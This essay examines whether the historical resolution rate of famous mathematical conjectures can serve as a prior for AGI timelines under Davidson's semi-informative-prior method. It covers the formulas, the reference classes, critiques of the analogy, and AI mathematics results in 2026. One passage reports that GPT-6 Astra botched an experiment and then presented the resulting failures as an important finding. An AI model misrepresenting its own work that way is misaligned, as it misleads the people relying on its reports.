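A better model would be able to solve more conjectures, and better models came out quickly in 2026. On FrontierMath Erdős, only the newest of the five models solved any problems. The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis came 45 days after the proof of the weaker version. How long the higher rate lasts depends on how long models keep improving faster than they use up the problems they can solve.

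## How was the rate turned into a probability for AGI?

Davidson's method treats each year of AI research since 1956 as a trial that either produces AGI or fails. Every trial has the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster starts with an estimate of that chance, called the first-trial probability, and lowers it after each year without AGI. The conjecture rate of 1/170 is one candidate for the starting estimate.

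### How failures lower the estimate

Davidson began with Laplace's rule of succession, which Sempere planned to test on open conjectures. After n failures, the rule gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of success on the next trial. It assumes two imaginary earlier observations, one success and one failure. If each year of AI research from 1956 counts as a trial, the rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years. The ten-year figure also depends on the arbitrary choice of a year as the unit, and using months instead raises it to 99%.

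Davidson's remedy is to add more imaginary failures. A forecaster with a first-trial probability of 1/N reasons as if there had already been one success in N tries, which Davidson calls one virtual success and N − 1 virtual failures. The forecast then follows in four steps:

1. After n real failures, the record is one success in N + n tries, so the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + n).
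2. The chance that the next year fails is (N + n − 1)/(N + n). If it does, the chance that the year after also fails is (N + n)/(N + n + 1), and so on.
3. In the product of these fractions over m years, each numerator cancels the denominator before it. What remains is (N − 1 + n)/(N − 1 + n + m).
4. This is the chance of m more failures, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of success.

The result is

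chance of AGI in the next m years = m / (N − 1 + n + m)

If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there have been no failures yet (n = 0), the chance of success within N − 1 years is exactly 50%. A probability of 1/300 therefore means a 50% chance of AGI within 299 years of starting.

The number of virtual successes, v, sets how fast the estimate falls. If the chance starts at 1/N, then after n years without success the chance for the next year is 1/(N + n/v). Davidson chose v by asking which changes in the estimate seemed reasonable. Suppose someone starts at 1/100 and sees 50 failures. With v = 0.1 the estimate drops to 1/600, which he thought far too drastic, because 50 failures in a row are not very surprising at 1/100. With v = 1 it falls to 1/150, and with v = 10 only to 1/105. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1, and used 1 for most of his calculations.

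### Four reference classes

Plausible changes to N affect the forecast more than changes to any other input. Davidson used four reference classes to choose it:

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Davidson's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; conservative estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most informative |
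| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter assumption | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

Davidson explains the figures for ambitious technologies in a supplement, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*. The advances he lists took 78 years on average, which would suggest a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50. He kept 1/50 as the optimistic estimate, for someone who thinks AGI resembles the quicker successes. He lowered the conservative estimate to 1/300, mainly because his list left out failed projects. At 1/300, the chance of AGI within the first 100 years is 25%.

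The 78-year average combines the time some technologies took to be invented with the time others took to spread. The entry for nuclear power runs from 1930, when physicists did not yet know about the strong nuclear force, to the first nuclear power plant in 1951. The entry for solar power runs from the first solar panel, in 1881, to 2017, when panels produced 2.6% of the world's electricity. Davidson's definition of AGI requires only a program that works and costs no more than a person, so the invention times are the better comparison. Counting only those would shorten the average considerably and raise the estimated probability of AGI.

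Two of the other classes give only upper limits. For technologies that transformed society, Davidson assumed there had been two such developments in history and that the chance of another in any year was proportional to that year's technological progress. AGI must be less likely than a transformative development of any kind, which gives the limit of 1/130. The class of technologies under development in 2020 is a check against absurd results. If scientists are working on ten transformative technologies and we expect fewer than one to arrive every 20 years, we can't give each of them a high chance.

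Davidson rated conjectures least informative, despite the good data on them, because he doubted that resolving one is much like developing AGI. Bergal had suggested a narrower use for her half-life of 117 years, which she thought might help forecast when open theoretical problems in AI will be solved, to the extent that they resemble problems in mathematics.

Davidson settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300, "perhaps higher". He combined the classes by judgement, so nobody can calculate how much the 1/170 from conjectures contributed. It probably did not set either end of the range. The upper end equals the looser limit from technologies under development in 2020. The lower end is close to a figure based on the record of ambitious technologies. In a shorter post for Open Philanthropy, Davidson favoured at least a 5% chance of AGI within the first 50 years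 of effort, based on that record. In the formula, that requires a first-trial probability of at least 1/951. If conjectures had any effect, they pulled the central estimate up a little.

Sempere suspected that Davidson had counted the same failures twice. People know that AGI is very ambitious partly because decades of research haven't produced it. Choosing a low first-trial probability for that reason, then lowering it again for each failed year, would make the forecast too pessimistic. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, replied that AGI would have looked highly ambitious in 1956 too, but conceded that knowing about the failures might have made his range too low. The 1/170 figure from conjectures is less prone to this problem because the dates used to calculate it have nothing to do with AI.

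### From 1/170 to a forecast for 2036

Davidson forecast the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, as seen from the end of 2020. Research had then failed for 64 years and had 16 left. With N = 170, the formula gives

16 / (169 + 64 + 16) = 16/249 = 6.4%

His central estimate of 1/300 gives a probability of 16/379, or 4.2%, and his range of 1/1000 to 1/100 gives 1.5% to 8.9%. Using the conjecture figure instead of his central estimate therefore raises the forecast by about half and keeps it within that range.

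These calculations assume that AGI is possible. In his final calculation, Davidson started with a 10% chance that AGI is impossible. Each year without AGI makes that slightly more likely, because failure is certain if AGI is impossible. With N = 170, the chance of 64 failed years is 169/233, or 73%, if AGI is possible. The chance that AGI is impossible therefore rises from 10% to 13% by the end of 2020, and the forecast for 2036 falls from 6.4% to 5.6%.

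Davidson's best-known result, an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, is higher than any of his calendar-year forecasts near the central estimate because he also measured effort in other ways. In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have ever spent on AI. When a field grows at a steady rate, it completes about the same number of such trials every year, and a field that grows faster completes more. Davidson took 4.3% a year as the normal growth of a research field and 11% as the growth of AI. One year of AI research then counts as about 2.5 ordinary years (ln 1.11 / ln 1.043 ≈ 2.5), so the 64 failures become 160 and the 16 years to come become 40. With N = 300 the chance is

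40 / (299 + 160 + 40) = 8.0%

Davidson's own, more careful calculation gives 7.9%. The same rough calculation with N = 170 gives 11%. A third version, which counts increases in the computing power used to develop AI systems, gives even higher forecasts. His 8% is a weighted average of all three, with some weight on AGI being impossible.

This adjustment is a doubtful fit for the conjecture figure. The number of mathematicians was growing over the period the conjectures cover, so 1/170 already reflects some growth. Davidson's method allows for that in principle by counting only growth above the normal rate. But his normal rate of 4.3% is for research in general, and Hisano and Sornette assumed that the number of mathematicians grew by about 2% a year. With 2% as the normal rate, each year of AI research would count as more than five ordinary years. The rest of this section therefore uses calendar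 years.

### Matching the rate or the median

The figure of 1/170 comes from an exponential curve with a constant yearly chance, whereas in Davidson's formula the yearly chance starts at 1/170 and then falls. The curve therefore reaches a cumulative probability of 50% after 117 years (its half-life), but the formula with N = 170 doesn't reach 50% until year 169.

A forecaster who thinks that the half-life is the more reliable fact can choose N to reproduce it. Since the median wait is N − 1, this requires N = 118, and the forecast becomes

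16 / (117 + 64 + 16) = 16/197 = 8.1%

With this choice, the yearly chance starts at 1/118, passes 1/170 after 52 years, and is 1/182 at the end of 2020.

One can also match the two curves at some other point. The exponential curve gives the share of conjectures resolved within t years, and the formula gives t/(N − 1 + t). Setting these equal and solving for N gives:

| Where the two curves agree | N | Chance of AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2020 |
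|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 170 | 6.4% |
| After 20 years | 160 | 6.7% |
| After 50 years | 146 | 7.1% |
| After 80 years | 133 | 7.5% |
| After 117 years | 118 | 8.1% |
| After 300 years | 62 | 11% |

The same data therefore support anything from 6.4% to 11%, depending on which part of the curve the forecaster wants to preserve. Matching after one year is the hardest choice to defend, because the yearly rate of 1/170 comes from a line fitted to the whole survival curve, which covers centuries, rather than from the first year of each conjecture. The data are also least trustworthy for the first years, because conjectures that mathematicians settle quickly seldom become famous.

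Davidson's own advice also favours matching a longer period. To show how to choose a first-trial probability, he imagines data in which 25% of hard computer science problems are solved within 20 years, and picks N = 61 so that the formula gives 25% after 20 years. He uses the same approach for ambitious technologies, where 1/50 corresponds to even odds within about 50 years. He puts a yearly rate straight into the formula only for conjectures.

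AI research will be 80 years old in 2036, so a forecast for that date depends mainly on how well the formula fits the first 80 years. Matching the curves at 80 years gives 7.5% instead of 6.4%. The difference is small compared with Davidson's range of 1.5% to 8.9%, but it shows that the "1/170" figure depends on where the curves are matched.

### When should failures lower the estimate?

A forecaster could also leave the rate at 1/170 whatever happens. The chance of AGI in the 16 years to 2036 is then

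1 − (169/170)^16 = 9.0%

This is the memoryless model Bergal fitted. It applies if AGI is a typical member of a class of problems that are all solved at the same known rate.

The two approaches diverge further over time. After 300 years, 17% of conjectures are still open on the exponential curve, while Davidson's formula with N = 170 gives a 36% chance that AGI has not arrived. After 1,000 years, the figures are 0.3% and 14%. Davidson's method assigns a substantial probability to AGI being very hard.

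The conjecture data don't justify this long tail, because an exponential curve fitted them well. Uncertainty about which class AGI belongs to can justify it. Suppose a forecaster takes the four point values in Davidson's table, 1/50, 1/170, 1/300 and 1/3000, and thinks it equally likely that each is AGI's true yearly chance. (Davidson offered 1/3000 only as a lower limit, so the equal weights are just for illustration.)

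1. In 1956, the forecaster's chance for the first year is the average of the four, which is 1/135.
2. At 1/50 a year, 64 failures in a row have a probability of 27%. The probabilities at the other three rates are 69%, 81% and 98%.
3. The failures therefore count against 1/50 and in favour of 1/3000. Weighting each rate by how well it predicted the failures gives a new average of 1/219.
4. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.7%.

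The four rates haven't changed. Their average has fallen because the forecaster now puts more weight on the lower ones, much as the average rate for a mix of easy and hard conjectures falls when the easy ones are solved first. This forecaster would have put the chance of no AGI after 300 years at 36%, the same as Davidson's formula gives with N = 170.

Davidson connects the number of virtual successes to the same idea. If AGI clearly belonged to one class whose members were all about equally hard, a forecaster should use many virtual successes and let failures count for little. If AGI might belong to several quite different classes, fewer are appropriate. For a first-trial probability of 1/170, the choice has these effects:

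| Virtual successes | Chance for 2021, after 64 failures | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/298 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 1/234 | 6.4% |
| 2 | 1/202 | 7.5% |
| 10 | 1/176 | 8.7% |
| No lowering at all | 1/170 | 9.0% |

The 6.4% figure starts from a rate based on conjectures alone, but its fall from that starting point reflects doubt about whether conjectures are the right class. Someone convinced that AGI is just like a famous conjecture, and that all famous conjectures have the same rate, should estimate 9.0%. Davidson's doubts are a good reason to let the estimate fall, but they are equally a reason to start from a figure based on several classes.

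### What counts as the first trial?

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2022), a visual guide to the method, describes the constant chance of success as "a somewhat dubious assumption". (The guide also gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%. That is his forecast for 2036, and the first-trial probability is 1/300, or 0.33%.)

A commenter on the guide went further and argued that the first trial has no clear meaning. Attempts at an invention have practically no chance of success until the necessary knowledge and materials exist. Ancient Greek inventors, for example, could have worked for centuries without producing an electric light bulb. Once those conditions are met, the chance rises quickly until success is almost certain. On this view, no single number describes the chance in both the first year and the last, so the chance in the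 first year gives a forecast no basis.

Another commenter answered with the example of Thomas Edison, who tested thousands of materials for the filament of his bulb. Each had a similar chance of working, so Edison could have found a good one early or late. The first commenter replied that Edison's work came at the end of a longer history. Humphry Davy had produced electric light early in the nineteenth century, and inventors had made dozens of working bulbs before Edison's went into mass production. A constant chance of success may describe Edison's search for a filament, but not the whole history of electric lighting.

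Davidson accepts that the chance of AGI in the very first years was lower than his formula implies. His simplest reply is to start counting later, and the start date turns out to matter less than one might expect. With N = 170, these are the results for 2036, seen from the end of 2020:

- Starting in 1945, with the first digital computer, gives 6.2%.
- Starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, gives 7.8%.
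- Starting in 5000 BC, and weighting each year by its technological progress, adds the equivalent of 139 failed years and gives 4.1%.

Forecasters also don't need to identify the first trial exactly, because the forecast depends only on the sum N + n, which was 234 at the end of 2020. Someone who began in 1956 with 1/170 and saw 64 failures makes the same forecasts from 2021 on as someone who began in 2021 with 1/234. The forecaster needs to defend the chance for the coming year and how fast it should fall, and the starting date is just one way of arriving at them.

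A second reply is to model the stages of development. In one of Davidson's alternative models, researchers must complete several steps in order, so the yearly chance of AGI starts out tiny, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. This pattern is closer to the history of the light bulb. He set this model and the original to give the same chance of AGI within 100 years. After a few decades, their yearly chances differed by less than a factor of two.

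They agree because the forecaster in both models doesn't know how many steps remain, and after several decades there might be only one left. Knowing the remaining steps would change the result a great deal. Suppose three problems are known to remain, each has gone unsolved since 1956, and progress on one wouldn't help with the others. Even with Laplace's optimistic rule, which gives each problem a 20% chance of being solved by 2036, the chance for all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. So this reply answers the objection only for someone who deliberately ignores what is known about how AI works. Davidson's method requires forecasters to ignore it, and the commenter was partly objecting to that.

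Davidson develops his third reply in Appendix 12 of his report. There he treats the trials as a convenient way to produce a probability distribution over the total number of years that AGI will require. For one virtual success, the chance that success comes in year n is

(N − 1) / ((N + n − 2) × (N + n − 1))

A forecaster can judge whether this distribution expresses a reasonable opinion without considering how Davidson derived it. With N = 170, it gives a 50% chance that AGI takes more than 169 years and a 36% chance that it takes more than 300. Davidson argues that other reasonable families of distributions would give similar forecasts if one chose their inputs in the same way, because the inputs largely determine the result.

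This is a good answer to the objection that the method requires AI research to be a lottery, but it is a weaker defence of 1/170. If the formula is only a way of stating an opinion about the total wait, the natural way to use the conjecture data is to compare total waits, which favours matching the median or the share resolved after 80 years. Davidson also calls the appendix's argument inconclusive because he tried only a few alternative models.

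### The same sum at the end of 2026

If AGI, as Davidson defines it, has not arrived by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failures, with ten years left until the end of 2036. The different readings of the data then give:

| Reading | Chance for 2027 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's central estimate, N = 300 | 1/370 | 2.6% |
| Conjecture rate, N = 170 | 1/240 | 4.0% |
| Conjecture median, N = 118 | 1/188 | 5.1% |
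| Fixed rate of 1/170 | 1/170 | 5.7% |

With N = 170, the forecast for 2036 has dropped from 6.4% to 4.0% in six years. Nearly all of the drop comes from having 10 years left instead of 16. The six years without AGI lower the yearly chance only from 1/234 to 1/240.

None of these figures take into account how much AI has improved. In 2021, Davidson thought this made his near-term forecasts too high, because the best systems then were nowhere near AGI. By the end of 2026, AI systems had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the omission is now more likely to make the forecast too low.

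Such evidence can easily outweigh the starting figure. Suppose a forecaster judges that the progress made by the end of 2026 was 50 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it is not. This factor of 50 is invented, and people will disagree about it far more than about N. For N = 170, the odds before considering progress are 10 to 239. Multiplying them by 50 gives 500 to 239, a probability of 68%. Starting from Davidson's central estimate of 1/300 instead gives 58%. With a factor of 5, the probabilities would be 17% and 12%.

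## Is a problem that is hard for the intellect a fitting analogue for AGI?

Davidson did not spell out why he doubted that resolving a conjecture is much like developing AGI, and Bergal offered her half-life only as a possible guide to open theoretical problems in AI. Neither of them wrote out an argument that would carry the figure all the way to AGI. Such an argument needs roughly these premises:

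1. AGI is waiting for one or more ideas that nobody has had yet.
2. Ideas of that kind arrive unpredictably, with about the same chance every year.
3. Famous conjectures are the best-recorded sample of waits for such ideas.

If all of these hold, 1/170 is a sensible first guess for AGI. Bergal's version needs fewer assumptions, because a theoretical problem in AI can be essentially a mathematical conjecture, such as a claim that some learning method always finds a good answer quickly. But engineers built today's language models without a theory that explains why they work so well. We can use a half-life for theoretical problems to estimate when AGI will arrive only if we also know how many of those problems must be solved first, and there may be none.

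### Does AGI wait on new ideas?

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, gave an interview to the research group Epoch AI before AI had resolved any major conjecture. He thought the biggest obstacle to AI doing good mathematical research, as in other fields, was that models couldn't do tasks that take a person six months. He wasn't sure whether that was all they lacked. He rarely has a brilliant idea that simply solves a problem, and he thinks a new technique is arguably a hundred known things put together.

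If Litt is right, there is no sharp distinction between problems that need a new idea and problems that need more work. The later proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which combined known concepts, fits his description. The analogy can still hold, since solving a conjecture and building AGI could both depend on how much work people do. But then forecasters should compare amounts of work instead of years, and AI research now gets far more work per year than any conjecture ever did.

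The premise about unpredictability has better support. In the 1940s André Weil proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. As Litt understands the history, people then expected a proof of the original soon, but it took about 80 more years. Litt gave existing attempts to adapt Weil's proof about a 15% chance of working within ten years. He expected at most one of the six open Millennium problems to be solved in that time, and none by AI on its own. The historical rate similarly implies 0.3 to 0.6 solutions in ten years. By late November 2026, two had been solved, with AI systems doing much of the work.

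So neither a well-informed expert's forecast nor the base rate predicted what happened. This is evidence that solutions are hard to predict, but it is also evidence against a constant yearly chance of a solution, because improvements in AI systems obviously caused the jump. Smaller jumps happen in ordinary mathematics too. Litt began thinking about one problem in 2016 and solved it in 2024, using a result that other mathematicians had proved only in 2023. His chance of finding that particular proof was close to zero before 2023 and high afterwards.

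Mathematicians can even predict when some problems will be solved. Litt has talked to number theorists who work out how much computing a problem needs and when computers will be fast enough, and he says their dates are reasonably accurate. If AGI depends mainly on computing power, a forecaster should make the same kind of calculation instead of using conjectures.

### One statement or many abilities?

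A conjecture is a single statement, whereas AGI must be able to do nearly everything people do with their minds. Davidson mentions that someone might give hard computer science problems little weight because AGI is more like a large collection of such problems than any one of them.

How much this matters depends on how the problems combine. Suppose AGI depends on k ideas, each with a chance of 1/170 a year, and that progress on one doesn't help with the others. If AGI needs all of them, then

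chance of having all k ideas within t years = (1 − e^(−t/170))^k

If the ideas are alternative routes and any one is enough, the rates add up instead:

chance of having at least one within t years = 1 − e^(−kt/170)

| Number of ideas | Median wait if AGI needs them all | Median wait if any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118 years | 118 years |
| 3 | 268 years | 39 years |
| 5 | 348 years | 24 years |
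| 10 | 460 years | 12 years |

The usual argument is that AGI needs many ideas, so it will probably come later than the conjecture rate suggests. The best reply is that the abilities don't arrive separately. Much the same method, training large neural networks first on text and then on problems with checkable answers, produced translation, programming and mathematical proof. Similarly, in mathematics, the proof of local smoothing also settled Kakeya's and Stein's conjectures. But Davidson's definition requires AGI to be able to do virtually every cognitive task, so it arrives only when the last of these abilities does, and even a method that produces most of them quickly could leave a few for much later.

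People also disagree about what counts as AGI. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines it as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. By that standard, he judged Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI in November 2026, with gaps in many tasks. He notes that his definition leaves out most jobs, because using a computer is only one part of them. Davidson's definition is stricter because it compares the program with any human rather than with most experts, and adds a limit on cost.

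AGI arrives sooner under a loose definition than under a strict one. A forecaster can deal with this by picking one definition and keeping to it, and conjectures can have rival versions too, as the Poincaré conjecture did. But people who agree on a definition of AGI can still disagree about whether a system meets it. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes exactly the stated theorem, while no program can confirm that a system does "virtually any" task. Two people who accept Davidson's definition could therefore date AGI several years apart. That gap matters a great deal for a forecast that ends in 2036, though it hardly matters for a half-life of 117 years.

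### Computing power, money and attention

For most of history, mathematicians needed little more than paper and a library, whereas AI has advanced largely because researchers could train bigger models on faster computers. Computing power has grown far more quickly than the number of mathematicians, so AGI is likely to come sooner than the conjecture rate suggests. For this reason, Davidson also measured trials by growth in computing power, which gave a central estimate of 15% for AGI by 2036 instead of 4%.

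One reply is that more computing won't help if the missing piece is an idea, and that spending can't keep growing at this pace forever. Another is that computers have also helped settle conjectures. Researchers used them to refute Euler's claim about fifth powers and to check the many cases in the proofs of the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture, so the historical rate already includes some help from machines. But that help was small by the standards of AI and came late in the period the data cover.

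Mathematical conjectures also attract far less money and attention than AI. According to Litt, the US government spends about $200 million a year on all of mathematics, and AI companies spend many times that on computing alone. A million-dollar prize is small by comparison, and most conjectures have no prize. Litt guesses that fewer than 20 people are actively working on the p-curvature conjecture, a question about differential equations that he has thought about a lot. Only a couple of thousand people would know what all the words in it mean.

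He thinks concentrated effort would settle some problems quickly. His example is whether some polynomial equation with rational coefficients has exactly the symmetries of the group M23. People have tried and failed to answer this, but he is confident that a "Manhattan project" with a substantial part of the government's mathematics budget would succeed. AI research already resembles such a project.

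Suppose, with made-up numbers, that AGI gets a hundred times as much effort as a typical famous conjecture. If that raises the yearly chance of success tenfold, from 1/170 to 1/17, the half-life falls from 118 years to 12. If it only doubles the chance, the half-life is still 59 years. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, and the choice between them changes the forecast more than any choice of how to fit the survival curve.

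The best argument for a small effect is that effort has diminishing returns. Litt expects someone who thinks about one problem in isolation to run out of things to try, and he believes having more mathematicians helps partly because they think in different ways. If most AI companies pursue similar approaches, a hundredfold budget buys far fewer than a hundred independent attempts. Litt also thought that for some problems, such as the Hodge conjecture, there were no ideas to fund. But that was hard to say of AI by 2026, when more computing power and better training were still producing better models.

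### Visible progress

An open conjecture gives few signs of how close it is to a solution, but AI researchers can watch scores rise on hundreds of tests. These scores give a forecaster better evidence than a base rate, though being able to watch them doesn't itself bring AGI nearer, except by attracting investors. The scores rose quickly up to the end of 2026, so taking them into account makes AGI look closer than 1/170 a year suggests.

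Partial progress can mislead, however, as Weil's proof did. Test scores have a further weakness, which Litt explained using FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems. A person solving one of these problems often needs insight to discover an intermediate result. A model that has learned the whole literature may already know that result, in which case the problem mostly tests the model's knowledge rather than its reasoning. Anyone who scored as well as the models of the time would probably have been a very successful researcher, but the models were not.

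Data from Greg Burnham of Epoch AI fit this explanation. The problems were rated for how much background, careful work and creativity they required. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did worse on problems that needed more background or more work, but the creativity rating made no difference to its score. If the same things made problems hard for people and for AI, all three ratings should have mattered.

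### Do years unsolved measure difficulty?

The analogy also assumes that a long wait shows a problem is hard. Litt told Burnham that he doesn't like human solving time as a measure of difficulty. The best students get about an hour and a half per problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and many professional mathematicians would take longer because they aren't practised in that narrow set of techniques. Litt thinks looking at the finished proof may be the best way to judge difficulty, but he warns that this tempts people to call any problem easy once AI has solved it.

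Years are an even worse measure of difficulty than hours, because most of them pass without anyone working on the problem. Litt describes nearly all problems as "attention-bottlenecked", meaning they stay open mainly because so few people have time to think about them. He and Aaron Landesman solved a problem that had been open for 40 years, and the solution was not interesting enough for the top journal.

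Even a problem that people work on can stay open more because they all take the same approach than because the proof is long or complex. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) describes Erdős problem 1196, which mathematicians had worked on for 60 years. They had followed Erdős in treating it as a question about probability. Liam Price, an amateur, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem statement, and it found a different route to a proof of less than a page.

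Litt also pointed out, on the other side, that very few well-known conjectures have turned out to have short proofs. A solution usually brings in many new ideas or relies on advances elsewhere in the field. If mathematicians regularly overlooked easy solutions, they should have found more of them by now. So for the most famous conjectures, a long wait probably does indicate difficulty, though it is a poor measure of how much.

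The survival curve is a fair way to predict how long another conjecture will stay open if it gets a typical amount of attention. For AGI, the reason conjectures stay open also matters. If it is largely that few people work on them, their waits are weak evidence about a goal that thousands of well-funded people are pursuing, and forecasts based on them will tend to be too long.

### Solving without understanding

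*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on 11 September 2026, presents a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The signatories accept that AI can solve major open problems, but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. They write that solving a famous problem used to be a certain sign of new insights, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. They fear that companies that treat famous problems as a benchmark will produce true statements faster than anyone can learn from them.

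Others agreed with the diagnosis but asked what should follow from it. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposed giving academic credit for explanations of why someone would think of an argument, rather than mainly for new proofs. M. Levent Doğan replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that universities had rewarded producing papers for decades, so it would be strange to blame machines for being good at it.

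In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) describes trying to prove Fermat's last theorem at about 11. He began by writing down the gaps between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the gaps between those are always 6. He found that repeatedly taking the gaps between successive nth powers eventually gives a constant, n × (n − 1) × … × 1. He made no progress on the theorem, but he had discovered a general rule. Davidson's formula treats a year without success only as a reason for pessimism, but in both mathematics and AI, failed years also produce tools that make later success more likely.

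The declaration does not make AI's proofs weaker evidence of ability, because Davidson defines AGI by what a program can do and what it costs. A correct proof counts in full even if nobody understands it. But the declaration does change how to interpret the historical waits. Until recently, someone had to understand a problem deeply to solve it, so the time to resolution measured how long people took to reach that understanding. If companies can build AGI without understanding how it works, as they did with language models, those waits are too long to be a good guide to when AGI will arrive.

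### Two readings of 2026

Famous conjectures were resolved in 2026 while AI still did poorly at ordinary office work. In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks that its own staff do, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders checked the models' work against a list of the requirements they would apply to an employee's, and a model could take over a task only if it met all of them.

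*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A human who submitted any of this work would have had to revise it or start again. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and gave them too little room to write their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding. In general, the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement.

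The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models again, including the two newest. None met the standard for employees on any task, even though the two newest led Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

"None" sounds worse for AI than it is. Hong and her colleagues had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt. A test that drops tasks once models can do them will always consist of tasks they can't yet do, just as a list of open conjectures contains only unsolved problems. Still, Epoch's employees regularly do the remaining tasks, which don't require the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

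This contrast may mean that difficulty for mathematicians is a poor guide to difficulty for AI. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote in the other response published by Proofs and Prompts that celebrated problems might turn out not to be especially hard for machines with enough computing power, and that this would itself be a discovery. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) found an extreme case in GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what its user wanted.

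A plausible reason for this is that a computer can check a proof. A company can therefore train a model on millions of attempts and reward the correct ones, then run it thousands of times on an open problem and keep any proof that passes. Research plans and graphics are harder to check.

AI performance was also uneven within mathematics. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four AI systems on ten research problems between 28 May and 1 June. Together, the systems solved seven. They tended to do best when a problem resembled published results. Three of them solved a geometry problem by adapting its author's earlier proof of a similar one, but none made substantial progress on a problem in another branch of geometry. Abouzaid and colleagues know of no way to test whether AI can come up with interesting conjectures or useful definitions. Inventing a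 new approach to AI is probably more like those activities than like proving a statement someone else has written down.

On the other reading, the proofs suggest that general ability is close. Doğan asked why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems while staying poor at the rest of mathematics. Litt's earlier view supports extending this question beyond mathematics. If long tasks were the main obstacle both in mathematics and elsewhere, success on the hardest mathematical problems suggests that AI is overcoming that obstacle. In September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president about the risks of AI. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, explains that mathematicians can see, without relying on AI companies, that the speed of development is worrying.

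Test scores give each reading some support. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics but scored 164 for software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The best model for mathematics is therefore not the best for software engineering, though it is close.

The first reading explains more of what happened in 2026 because, unlike the second, it accounts for why AI succeeded at checkable tasks first. But it concerns what is hard for AI, while the conjecture rate reflected what is hard for people. So far mostly people have been trying to build AGI, so their record on difficult problems could still be relevant even if those problems are easy for AI. The first reading does undermine the inference from "AI proved the Riemann hypothesis" to "AI can do nearly everything". The proofs are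 evidence of general ability, but much weaker evidence than they would be if a person had produced them.

Both readings could also be right, since checkable work may have come first and the rest may follow soon. Large gains on open-ended tasks over the next few rounds of Epoch's test would favour the second reading, as would conjectures or definitions by AI that mathematicians build on.

### When AI sets the rate

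One might try to repair the analogy by replacing 1/170 with 1/3, since two of the six open Millennium problems were solved in 2026.

The results would vary widely with the formula used. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, Davidson's formula with a first-trial probability of 1/3 gives a 12% chance of AGI by 2036, because 70 years without AGI outweigh the high starting probability. A fixed probability of 1/3 a year gives 98%.

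The more serious problem is circularity. People settled the earlier conjectures mostly without AI, so the old rate gave independent evidence of how long hard intellectual goals take. The 2026 rate is high because AI systems became good at mathematics. Using it to forecast AGI therefore amounts to arguing that AI will soon be very capable because it is already very capable at proving things. The rate adds nothing to that fact, and relying on it hides the question of how far skill at proof extends to other work.

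It also makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. In the earlier example, a forecaster started from 1/170 and reached 68% by multiplying the odds by 50 for AI's progress. That progress already includes the proofs of 2026. If the forecaster also raises the starting figure to 1/3 because of those proofs, the answer rises to 87% without any new evidence.

AI's success in mathematics could still bring AGI closer in a way that isn't circular. Systems that prove theorems might solve the theoretical problems in AI that Bergal had in mind, or speed up AI research in general. A forecaster who believes this should estimate the effect on AI research directly, since the number of conjectures solved each year doesn't measure it.

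The historical rate should therefore use only data through the end of 2025, before AI had resolved any of the famous conjectures. Later resolutions belong with the test scores and the work tests, as evidence of what AI can do.
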